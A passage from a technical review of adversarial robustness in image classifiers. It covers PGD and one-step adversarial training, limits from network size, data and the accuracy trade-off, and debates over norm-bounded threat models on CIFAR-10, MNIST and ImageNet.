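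The network had 52.5% accuracy under ten steps of PGD and 39.2% under 2,000 steps. Adding blocks that smooth the network's internal features raised accuracy under 2,000 steps to 42.6%. Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy to 62.3%, compared with 78.9% after ordinary training. The attacks tried to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class, which is easier to resist than an attack that succeeds with any wrong class, so these figures aren't comparable with the 43% that one-step and free training reached at ε = 2.

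The same network, without the smoothing blocks, also resisted transfer attacks. Xie and colleagues took the five best attacks from the 2017 competition, doubled the budget to 32, and counted an image as correct only if all five failed. The network had 43.1% accuracy on this test, compared with 0.04% for the winning defence of 2017.

This result shows that multi-step training can work at ImageNet scale, but not that 30 steps are necessary, because the experiment included no one-step network for comparison. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training on ImageNet did not collapse at ε = 2 or 4. At ε = 6, FGSM training from a random start collapsed after three passes over the training data while plain FGSM did not, the reverse of what they saw on CIFAR-10. They did not repeat the ImageNet runs with several random seeds, so this difference could be due to chance.

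### One-step training in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the faster methods and study the collapse. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trains its robust models with free adversarial training to save computation, and *SORA* (2026), which proposes a new attack for fast training, uses FGSM and free training as baselines.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, the one-step attack begins to lower the loss on a few training images instead of raising it. FGSM also lowers the loss in the one-pixel example with a budget of 1. Penalizing these cases during training prevented the collapse with negligible extra computation.

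Researchers still dispute the cause of the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes it to the network forgetting features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the one-step perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a planted pattern that controls a network's answer. This is close to the older idea of label leaking. The two accounts may describe the same event, since a network that responds to the attack's pattern could also lose features it no longer needs.

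### The objective or the solver?

Later work suggests that a strong solver was not strictly necessary in 2017. Single-step training with some precautions recovers most of the robustness of PGD training at ε = 8, although plain FGSM with the same objective leaves the network with no robustness. The most important requirement is that the attack keeps finding high-loss points as the network changes. Seven PGD steps did that at ε = 8 without special care, and extra steps still add a few points of robust accuracy, more at larger perturbation budgets. Multi-step attacks also helped the development of single-step methods, because they were needed to reveal the collapse under plain FGSM training.

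An experiment to test whether training needs a strong attack or only a reliable one would fix the network, the data, the training schedule and ε, and repeat every run with several random seeds. One set of runs would vary only the attack, using one, two, seven and 30 steps, and one step with GradAlign. Throughout training, the experimenters would measure the ratio of the loss each attack reaches to the loss a very long PGD run reaches. If final robustness follows that ratio and not the number of steps, a reliable attack is enough, and a strong one uses more computation than needed to get that reliability.

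The other set would keep a 30-step solver but change the objective by taking the examples from a fixed, separately trained network. Training on these strong examples would not minimize the current network's own worst-case loss. If the resulting networks resisted white-box PGD, the min-max objective would matter less than Mądry and colleagues believed. That outcome is unlikely, because ensemble-trained networks learned partly from one-step examples taken from fixed, separately trained networks, and they failed against white-box attacks.

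## What limits robust accuracy: network size, amount of data or an unavoidable trade-off

Training with stronger attacks adds only a few points of robust accuracy, so weak training attacks can't explain why the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of 2017 still misclassified 54.2% of test images under a 20-step attack. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits error under attack into natural error, the share of images a network misclassifies without any attack, and boundary error, the share it classifies correctly until an adversary pushes them across a decision boundary. The 2017 network had a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of 41.5%, so most of its failures were on images it classified correctly without an attack but that lay too close to a decision boundary.

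The network might have been too small to represent a robust boundary, in which case a larger one would help. Or CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images might have been too few to learn one, in which case more images would help. Possibly, though, no classifier can be both highly robust and highly accurate on clean images. That trade-off would come from the data themselves, so neither a larger network nor more images would remove it.

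### Network size

Kurakin and colleagues tested the effect of network size on ImageNet by multiplying the number of filters in every convolution of Inception v3 by a factor between 0.5 and 2. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the parameters, because the weights connect each filter in one layer to each filter in the next. For each factor, they trained one network normally and another on one-step adversarial examples. They measured robustness as the ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy, because wider networks were more accurate on clean images.

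Ordinary networks had the best ratio at a middle size. For adversarially trained networks, the ratio under one-step attacks rose with size throughout the range and approached 1 at twice the normal width. Under multi-step attacks it also mostly rose with size, but no network came near 1. A high one-step ratio is weak evidence of robustness, because at normal width and ε = 8 it was already 0.96, while the ratio under the multi-step attack on the least likely class was 0.04.

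Mądry and colleagues argued that robust classification needs a more complicated decision boundary than standard classification. Suppose two two-pixel images of class A have the values (0, 0.3) and (1, 0.3), and one image of class B has the values (0.5, 0.5). A horizontal line at 0.4 separates the classes. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15, the allowed perturbations of each image fill a square, and the line cuts through all three squares. No other straight line works, because a line that stays above both A squares must pass through the B square or above it. A boundary that dips below the B square between the two A squares separates the classes, but a linear classifier can't represent it.

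Madry et al. tested the effect of network size on MNIST, starting with a network that had two convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a hidden layer of 64 units, and repeatedly doubling its size. The worst-case training loss fell as the network grew. When trained against PGD at ε = 0.3, the smallest networks gave every digit the same label. A network that gives each of the ten labels a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3 on every image, whatever the adversary does. A small network that classifies clean digits well, but gives the correct label a probability of only 0.01 after an attack, has a worst-case loss of 4.6. Minimizing the worst-case loss therefore favors the network that ignores its input, unless the network is large enough to reach a loss below 2.3.

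On CIFAR-10, Madry and colleagues compared a standard residual network with one ten times wider, which has roughly 100 times as many parameters. After PGD training at ε = 8, the standard network had 79.4% clean accuracy and 43.7% accuracy under the 20-step attack, and the wide one had 87.3% and 45.8%. The extra parameters added 7.9 points of clean accuracy but only 2.1 points of robust accuracy. The ratio of robust to clean accuracy, which Kurakin and colleagues used to measure robustness, fell slightly from 0.55 to 0.52. Size clearly mattered on MNIST, where small networks failed altogether, but this comparison gives little reason to think that a still wider network would have raised robust accuracy far above 46% on CIFAR-10.

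In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke gave a theoretical reason to expect that robust networks need to be large. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant K, the steepest slope a function has anywhere. If a classifier's score is 1 at an image and K is 10, the score can't reach 0 within a distance of 0.1, so the prediction can't change there. They proved that, for a broad class of data with noisy labels, any network that fits the training data with error below the noise level has a K of at least about √(nd/p), where n is the number of examples, d is the number of values in each example and p is the number of parameters. A smooth fit therefore takes about nd parameters, while about n are enough to fit the labels at all. For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million.

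The formula leaves out constants and concerns Euclidean distance, so it doesn't show how large a network must be for the ℓ∞ problem. Satisfying it is also necessary for a network to be smooth, but not sufficient. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) concludes from results of this kind that robust training needs many parameters and a great deal of data.

### Why robust learning can need more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared the accuracy of PGD-trained networks on attacked training images and attacked test images. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network fitted the training set almost completely even under attack, but its accuracy on attacked test images was only 47%, about 50 points lower. On MNIST, both figures were around 90%. The CIFAR-10 network was evidently large enough to be robust on the images it had seen,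 but that robustness did not carry over to new ones.

To study this gap, they used a Gaussian model simple enough to analyse. In this model, an image is a list of d numbers, and its label y is 1 or −1. The image equals yθ plus random noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, where θ is a fixed list that the learner doesn't know. The Euclidean length of θ is √d, so its typical coordinate has a size of about 1.

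Suppose d is 10,000, every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, and σ is 5. A single coordinate is a weak predictor of the class, since its sign matches that of yθ only 58% of the time. But a learner can take a single labelled example (x, y), set w = yx, and classify each new image x′ by the sign of w · x′. For a new image of class 1, this score averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier errs on fewer than one image in 10,000. The error is this low because the noise in the coordinates mostly cancels out, while the small contributions from θ add up.

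An ℓ∞ adversary can lower any linear classifier's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Because w comes from one noisy example, its coordinates are mostly noise. Their absolute values average about 4.1 and sum to about 41,000, so with ε = 0.25 the score falls by just over 10,000, and the classifier gets about half of the images wrong. If the learner instead averages yx over 25 examples, the noise in w shrinks from 5 to 1 and the sum falls to about 11,700. The adversary can then lower the score by only about 2,900, and the classifier still gets almost every image right.

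The number of examples needed depends on d because a problem with more coordinates can tolerate more noise. With 16 times as many coordinates and twice the noise, a classifier trained on one example is still just as accurate on clean images. But reducing the noise in w to its previous level takes four times as many examples, so the number needed grows with the square root of d.

Schmidt and colleagues proved this in general for noise of at most a constant times d to the power ¼. One example is enough for a clean error of at most 1%, while about ε²√d examples, up to a constant factor, are enough for a robust error of at most 1%. They also proved that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, any learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half, which is what a classifier gets by always giving the same answer.

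The limit applies to every algorithm because the adversary can exploit the learner's uncertainty about θ. Suppose the coordinates of θ are drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After one example with σ = 5, the learner's best estimate of a coordinate is typically only about 0.2 away from zero. An adversary with ε = 0.25 can cancel most of these estimates by shifting each input coordinate in the opposite direction, which leaves the learner with little information to tell the classes apart. The same shift works on every image of a class, so it also fools other classifiers trained on the same examples.

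### Why MNIST is easier

If robustness always required many more examples than clean accuracy, the success on MNIST would be hard to explain, so Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model. Its coordinates are always 1 or −1, much as MNIST pixels are nearly always black or white. Each class has a typical pattern, and each coordinate of an image matches its class's pattern with probability slightly above one half. As in the first model, one example is enough for good clean accuracy, but a linear classifier needs many more for robustness.

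A nonlinear classifier can learn robustly with no more examples than ordinary learning needs if it first replaces each coordinate with its sign. If the adversary moves a coordinate from 1 to 0.7, this step turns it back into 1, and the attack has no effect for any ε below 1. The PGD-trained MNIST network learned thresholds that work in a similar way.

Their experiments agree with both models. As they trained on larger subsets of SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. On MNIST, adding a thresholding step greatly reduced the number of training digits needed for robustness, and at ε = 0.1 this step gave nearly the best results of the time with no other change to the network or the training algorithm. They suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly, but they had no larger version of the dataset to test this.

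### An unavoidable trade-off

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a classification problem in which unlimited data would not help. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label, 1 or −1, with probability 0.95 and has the opposite sign otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the label.

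Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. Each weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time, but their average has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An adversary with ε = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by that much towards the wrong label, which gives the average the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The attack barely changes the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

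In this problem, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. To be right on 99% of inputs, it must be right on at least four fifths of the 5% whose strong feature is wrong, which means following the weak features there. When the strong feature is right, the adversary can shift the weak features until they look like those of the other class. The input is then indistinguishable from one of the other class with a wrong strong feature, so the classifier gets at most one fifth of these inputs right. They make up 95% of all inputs, and one fifth of 95% is 19%. By the same argument, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy.

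This argument doesn't depend on training data, so even someone who knew the distribution exactly would face the same trade-off. The most accurate classifier for this problem is not robust. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that a linear classifier trained on it in the ordinary way reaches over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy, while one trained on the worst-case loss reaches 95% on both.

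"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" found signs of a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy on real images. With few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, as extra data would be expected to. This benefit shrank with more images, and on the full datasets adversarial training lowered clean accuracy. Linear classifiers trained on only the MNIST pixels most correlated with the label were fairly robust without adversarial training. Adding less correlated pixels raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness.

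Tsipras and colleagues acknowledged that perfectly accurate and robust classifiers may exist for standard image datasets, since people seem to come close to this. Even then, they argued, networks trained in the usual way might rely on features that an adversary can manipulate, and would lose accuracy when adversarial training stops them from using those features.

In 2020, Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues argued that the construction doesn't resemble natural images. They found that even the closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes differ by about 0.21 in some pixel value, while perturbing both images by 8/255 can close a gap of only 0.063. The balls around images of different classes therefore don't overlap, and a classifier that gives every point in a ball the label of its centre would be both accurate and robust on these images.

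This shows that such a classifier exists for the dataset, but it is weaker evidence that one exists for the distribution the dataset comes from. In the problem with 10,000 weak features, any two samples almost certainly differ by several units in some feature, while two perturbations together can close a gap of only 0.12. A dataset drawn from that problem would therefore pass the test, although the trade-off provably exists there. A better test is whether clean and robust accuracy can rise together when networks get more data and more parameters.

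### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in 2020 how much robust accuracy was lost to the shortage of data, or to the way training used the data. They followed PGD training over many passes through the images and found that accuracy on attacked test images peaked soon after the first drop in the learning rate, then fell, while accuracy on attacked training images kept rising. They called this robust overfitting. In ordinary training of deep networks, test accuracy rarely declines this way and often keeps improving long after the network fits its training images. Stopping at the peak worked at least as well as the other remedies they tried.

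On RobustBench, the 2017 PGD-trained network has 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the early-stopped network has 53.42%. Part of this difference comes from the newer network being twice as wide. Zhang and colleagues' method, TRADES, adds a penalty to the clean loss for the largest change in the network's output that an adversary can cause, and a weight on the penalty sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy. TRADES scores 53.08% with the narrower network and a very slightly smaller perturbation budget, so its advantage over plain PGD training with early stopping looks small.

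### Unlabelled and generated images

In the Gaussian model, the extra examples needed for robustness don't need labels. A classifier built from one labelled example makes fewer than one mistake in 10,000, so it can label thousands of new examples almost perfectly. The average of those examples then gives a robust classifier. Carmon and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2019 and applied the same idea to CIFAR-10. They took 500,000 unlabelled images from a larger collection, labelled them with an ordinary network, and used them in adversarial training. The adversarially trained network has 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack.

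Later work replaced the collected images with generated ones. The table shows RobustBench scores at ε = 8 for a single architecture, WideResNet-70-16, so network size is constant. The training methods also differ in other details.

| Training images | Year | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.20% |
| With extra real images | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.88% |
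| With 100 million generated images | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| With 50 million images from a better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The last row is from Wang and colleagues, who used a newer diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. They generated half as many images as the 2021 group and gained more than four points, so image quality mattered as well as quantity.

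These results support the data explanation, but not its strictest form, in which 50,000 images contain too little information for more than 57% robust accuracy. The generator learned only from the CIFAR-10 training images, which is why the leaderboard counts these networks as using no extra data. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound covers every learning algorithm, including one that trains a generator and then uses its output, so if the images had contained too little information, generated images could not have raised robust accuracy to 70%. Earlier training methods therefore failed to use some of the information in the images. A generator probably helps by giving the network new, plausible images in place of the ones it would otherwise memorize.

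Network size also matters more when there are enough training images. Among networks trained in 2021 on the same 100 million generated images, robust accuracy was 58.63% for an 18-layer residual network, 63.44% for WideResNet-28-10 and 66.11% for WideResNet-70-16. Without extra images, moving from WideResNet-34-20 to WideResNet-70-16 had raised robust accuracy by only 0.34 points, from 56.86% to 57.20%.

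### Scaling laws

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured size and data together. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images from generators of different quality, and with few exceptions showed each image to a network only once. They then fitted a formula for the test loss:

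loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. B and E also depend on how closely the generated images match real ones. Each term corresponds to one of the competing explanations. A/N^α is the loss that a larger network would remove, B/D^β is the loss that more images would remove, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and images. If D is small, B/D^β makes up most of the total loss and a larger network makes little difference, which fits the 0.34-point gain above.

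According to the fitted formula, a fixed amount of computation is best used by increasing network size N and the amount of data D at about the same rate, provided the images are good. Earlier work had used networks that were too large for their data. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same computation as Wang and colleagues' network of 267 million, reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, almost a percentage point more than theirs. A larger network trained with more computation reached 73.71%, and its clean accuracy was 93.68%. It trained on 500 million images, including 300 million distinct generated ones.

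The formula also predicts that, with images of the quality they could generate, the loss would be 0.61 after 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, thousands of times the computation used for the best network. E makes up 0.56 of that loss. They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with perfect generated images and unlimited computation, and they attribute this plateau to perturbed images that people also misread. They estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available.

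The 90% figure is uncertain because the prediction extends the fitted curve by about nine powers of ten, although three ways of fitting the data gave similar results. E measures the error that one family of convolutional networks can't remove with one training method. Another architecture might have a lower E, so it isn't necessarily the minimum error possible for all classifiers.

The relative importance of model size and data also depends on the attack. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that a tenfold increase in model size reduced attack success rates by about 13.4% on average, and a tenfold increase in data by about 3.2%. Those attacks were corruptions and changes of style, so the figures can't be compared with results for a norm-bounded adversary.

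### How much clean accuracy does robustness cost?

Clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 have both risen since 2017, which we would not expect if they were in direct conflict. On RobustBench, clean accuracy rose from 87.14% for the 2017 network to 93.68% for the 2024 one, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44.04% to 73.71%. The gap between the two, which Zhang and colleagues call boundary error, fell from 43.1 to 20.0 percentage points.

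Robust networks still have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks from the leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The robust networks were 7.6 points less accurate on average, and every one that could be matched was less accurate than its ordinary counterpart. For ℓ2 perturbations of at most 0.5, a weaker threat, the average gap was 3.5 points. On CIFAR-100, which has the same number of training images divided among 100 classes, the average gap was 17.5 points.

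The loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on data, which the average does not show. Bunzel puts the clean accuracy of WideResNet-70-16 under ordinary training at 95.34%, a figure taken from a related architecture. Compared with that figure, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 10 points with the CIFAR-10 images alone and by 2 points with Wang and colleagues' generated images. Most of the apparent trade-off in the first case therefore came from having too little data or using it badly. The remaining 2 points probably understate the loss, because the ordinary network was trained without the 50 million generated images.

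The evidence suggests that the main limit in 2017 was the amount of data and how well training used it. Network size became important once there was enough data. The loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training has shrunk but not disappeared.

### The best result as of late 2026

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, measured with AutoAttack on the full test set. This is still the highest confirmed result. The leaderboard listed it first in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June.

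Bunzel instead names MeanSparse as the most robust network, with 75.28% robust accuracy. MeanSparse modifies Bartoldson and colleagues' trained network by suppressing small variations in its internal features. Its higher score holds only under AutoAttack, and an adaptive attack reduced it to 73.10%, below the score of the original network. Progress has been slower on harder data. According to RobustBench, the best known robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 42.66%, also from a network that Wang and colleagues trained on generated images.

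To test whether generated images can fully replace real ones, researchers could collect several million new labelled photographs in the CIFAR-10 classes, then train the same network once on these and once on an equal number of generated images. If the real images gave much higher robust accuracy, the limit would be the original 50,000 images used to train the generator. If the accuracy were the same, the limit would lie in the architecture, the training method or the perturbed images themselves.

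Testing whether the trade-off is unavoidable needs a different experiment, in which the weight on robustness in TRADES varies from zero to a large value. Researchers would repeat this with larger and larger networks and correspondingly more training images, and record how much clean accuracy falls between the lowest and highest weights. If the drop shrank towards zero, that would mean the trade-off on natural images comes from limited network size and data. If it levelled off at one or two percentage points for several architectures, however much the networks and datasets grew, that would be good evidence of the kind of conflict that Tsipras and colleagues constructed.

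## Are norm-bounded perturbations the right target?

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 73.71%, applies to attacks that change each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. Real attackers don't have to stay within that limit, and people don't judge how similar two images look by the largest change to a single pixel. Researchers have therefore disputed whether robustness inside a norm ball is worth pursuing and how useful it is once achieved.

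### How the budgets became standard

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest ℓ2 change that produced a chosen label, without setting a limit on its size, and reported its root-mean-square size per pixel. They assumed the label stays the same within some small distance of each image but did not say how small. For their 100-100-10 MNIST network, the average change was 0.058 per pixel, or an ℓ2 length of about 1.6.

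In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues justified a fixed ℓ∞ budget by the limited precision of image files. This argument treats each pixel separately, which leads to the ℓ∞ norm, but for 8-bit images it justifies a budget of only 1/255. On MNIST they used 0.25, about 64 times as much, because people can still read digits after changes of that size. Later budgets also rely on people still being able to recognize the image.

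By 2016 researchers were using three norms, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ0 (the number of altered pixels), and Carlini and Wagner designed attacks for each. They chose these norms because most earlier work had used one of them and because the designers of defensive distillation had claimed security under two. They said that none perfectly measured human perceptual similarity, did not judge which was best, and left the search for a better one to others.

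Mądry and colleagues wrote their 2017 objective for any set of allowed perturbations, then used an ℓ∞ ball in training. They gave no reason in the main text for choosing ε = 0.3 on MNIST or 8 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST value may reflect what training could achieve. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) retrained the MNIST network with ten values of ε. Accuracy under PGD was 91.1% at ε = 0.3 and 11.35% at 0.4. Since 11.35% of the MNIST test digits are 1s, the network trained at 0.4 had presumably learned to answer 1 every time.

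The value of 8 has no such experiment behind it. Kurakin and colleagues had used values up to 16 on ImageNet because people see such changes as slight noise. The public challenges of 2017 then fixed 0.3 and 8, and any new defence had to use the same values to be compared with the PGD-trained networks. This need for comparison probably explains why the values are still used better than any theory of perception does. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard still uses 8, as does Bunzel's 2026 comparison.

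### Converting one budget into another

A perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of ε on an image with d values can have a Euclidean (ℓ2) length of up to ε√d and a total change (ℓ1 length) of up to εd. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74 and a total change of up to 96. The table gives the largest changes that six budgets from this literature allow, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

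| Budget | Largest change to one value | Largest ℓ2 length | Largest total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 of 2000/255 | 1 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ of 0.3 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 235 |
| MNIST, ℓ2 of 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 42 |
| MNIST, 12 pixels | 1 | 3.5 | 12 |

None of the three CIFAR-10 sets contains another. A network that withstands every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 must also withstand every ℓ2 change of up to 0.031, because no single value can change by more than the perturbation's ℓ2 norm. But 0.031 is only a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Conversely, covering the whole ℓ∞ ball would require an ℓ2 guarantee at 1.74, three and a half times the usual budget. Robustness in one norm therefore proves very little about robustness in another, although training for one may still help with the other in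 practice.

Some changes that people hardly notice are large in every norm. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of moving an image by one pixel. If a digit is a vertical white stroke 20 pixels high on black, moving it sideways by one pixel turns 20 pixels black and 20 others white. The largest change to any pixel is 1, the ℓ2 length of the change is 6.3 and the number of altered pixels is 40, all far beyond the MNIST budgets in the table.

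Other changes of modest length replace the subject of a picture. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet photograph, using a change of ℓ2 length 19. Random noise of the same length leaves the goldfinch recognizable. The ImageNet budget of 16 allows an ℓ2 length of about 28 in a 256 × 256 image, so an ℓ2 ball large enough to cover that budget would also contain the pineapple image.

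### The case for a precise set

A stated norm and budget let researchers compare and refute claims of robustness, as the rules for testing defences require. Also, if no change within the budget alters the class, every point in the ball has the same label as its centre, so nobody has to label the millions of new images that PGD produces during training. With a richer set, such as all images that still show the same cat, a person or a very good classifier would have to decide which images belong.

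Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, write that the ℓ∞ problem of 2014 was meant as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, in the hope that its solution would carry over to other problems. Mądry and colleagues similarly called robustness against well-defined classes of adversaries "an important stepping stone towards fully resistant deep learning models".

Norm-bounded perturbations are also a useful target because an attacker who may alter an image in any way that keeps its content can do at least as much damage as one confined to the ball, provided that every change in the ball keeps the content. The CIFAR-10 network of 2017, which classified 45.8% of images correctly under a PGD attack, would therefore do no better against the freer attacker. Robustness inside the ball is not enough, however, because that attacker may still succeed with changes outside it.

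### Would a real attacker stay inside the ball?

Gilmer and colleagues surveyed more than fifty papers on defences and found nearly the same rules in all of them. The attacker receives a random image and may add a perturbation of norm at most ε. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need an undetectable change, and found no compelling example.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) gives examples that show how different real constraints are. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but viewers will put up with cropping or a wide border. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement but can write the message from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. A thief unlocking a stolen phone with a face can show the camera anything. The most common example in papers on adversarial examples was a stop sign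 altered to fool a self-driving car, but an attacker could cover the sign or knock it over.

They also attacked the PGD-trained MNIST network under a looser rule, which allowed any change that left the digit readable. Their attack altered only background pixels, those more than two steps from any bright pixel, and reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. A cruder attack, made without access to the network's parameters, drew a line across the image at a random angle and needed a median of six tries to cause an error. Raising ε can't protect against these images, because they lie so far from the originals that a ball containing them would also contain digits of other classes.

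Adversarial training can help an attacker who submits unaltered images until the network gets one wrong. On CIFAR-10, the ordinarily trained network from 2017 misclassified 4.8% of clean images and the PGD-trained one 12.7%, so the attacker would need about 21 tries on average against the first and 8 against the second. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that defences that raise clean error should count as less secure unless their designers can argue otherwise.

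Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point, and their paper includes both views. He argued that the number of errors matters less to security than how easily an attacker can find, repeat and transfer them. FGSM tries only one point per image, yet most undefended networks are very likely to misclassify it. He suggested weighting clean and robust accuracy by how often the designers expect an attack. In one such calculation, adversarial logit pairing beat an undefended network only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. That calculation relied on a ten-step attack, and Engstrom and colleagues showed that PGD could badly overstate the robustness of logit pairing, so the true threshold is probably much higher.

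The criticism applies to defences proposed for security, not to the use of norm balls to study how networks generalize or to improve clean accuracy, as AdvProp did.

### The MNIST network under other norms

Sharma and Chen were early to attack the PGD-trained MNIST network with perturbations outside the ball it was trained on. Their attack minimizes a mixture of ℓ1 and ℓ2 length, which concentrates the change in fewer pixels. They built the examples on three ordinary networks and transferred them to the PGD-trained one. At one setting, the examples fooled it on 94.5% of 1,000 digits, and the perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 4.2. PGD examples that fooled it slightly more often had perturbations with an average ℓ2 length of 13.3, which covered the digit in visible noise.

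The network's designers never claimed it could withstand such changes, so the result doesn't refute them. It is also less damaging than the success rate suggests, because Mądry and colleagues had noted that perturbations of ℓ2 length 4.5 could confuse a person. At an average length of 2.6, the attack fooled the network on 39.9% of digits. Sharma and Chen judged the visual distortion by inspecting example images, without asking a panel of viewers.

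Schott and colleagues tested the same network with many attacks under three norms. They compared it with their own classifier, which learns a separate model of what each digit looks like and chooses the digit whose model best explains the image. One version of their classifier also rounds every pixel to black or white. The table gives accuracy, counting an image as correct only if all the attacks fail.

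| Network | ℓ∞ of 0.3 | ℓ2 of 1.5 | 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| PGD-trained, 2017 | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| Schott and colleagues | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| Schott and colleagues, with rounding | 77% | 39% | 82% |

Training against ℓ∞ perturbations made the network weaker than an ordinary one against changes to a few pixels. Changing four pixels was enough to fool it on half of the digits, compared with nine for the ordinary network. The median ℓ2 change needed to fool it was 1.4, although it was above 5 in the 2017 tests. Those tests used gradients, which the network's pixel thresholds hide, while the attack that found the smaller changes used only the predicted label.

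The choice of ε can also decide which network looks best. At 0.3 the PGD-trained network leads the rounding version by 11 points, but its accuracy drops sharply just beyond the ε used in training, and at 0.35 the rounding version is well ahead. Schott and colleagues prefer to report the median distance to an adversarial example, which requires no threshold. Their own method did not scale to CIFAR-10, where a first attempt reached only 54% accuracy on clean images.

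### Training for several norms at once

If one norm is too narrow, training on several may not solve the problem, because robustness to all of them at once can be impossible. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, using the classification problem of Tsipras and colleagues. In that problem, an ℓ∞ adversary can turn all the weak features towards the wrong label but barely moves the strong one. Tramèr and Boneh added an ℓ1 adversary with a total budget of 2, which is just enough to flip the strong feature from 1 to −1 without changing the weak ones.

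If the label is 1 and the ℓ∞ adversary attacks, the strong feature is 1 about 95% of the time and the weak features lean towards −1. The same is true if the label is −1 and the ℓ1 adversary attacks by flipping the strong feature. The two cases look identical, so no classifier can tell them apart. Any classifier's error rates against the two adversaries must therefore average at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

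The trade-off between norms is less extreme on real images. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, half the usual one, and an ℓ1 budget of 2000/255. A network trained only on ℓ∞ examples had 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, but 16.4% when the attacker could choose either norm for each image. Training on whichever of the two attacks did more damage raised accuracy against that attacker to 61.1%, about five points below the 66.2% that a network could have reached by matching, on each norm, a network trained only for that norm.

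MNIST was harder, although separate networks can resist each norm well. When ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks were all allowed, an ℓ∞-trained network had 6.8% accuracy, and training on all three attacks gave only about 50%. The jointly trained networks had again learned to threshold pixels, so the training loss fell while gradient-free attacks still succeeded. Multi-step training can therefore produce gradient masking too, although this had not been seen in PGD training with the ℓ∞ norm alone.

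Adding norms also does not cover attackers who combine different kinds of change. A CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ∞ noise and on small rotations and shifts had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker could use either one, and 56.0% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both. Each added type of attack also lengthens training.

### Perturbations that change the true label

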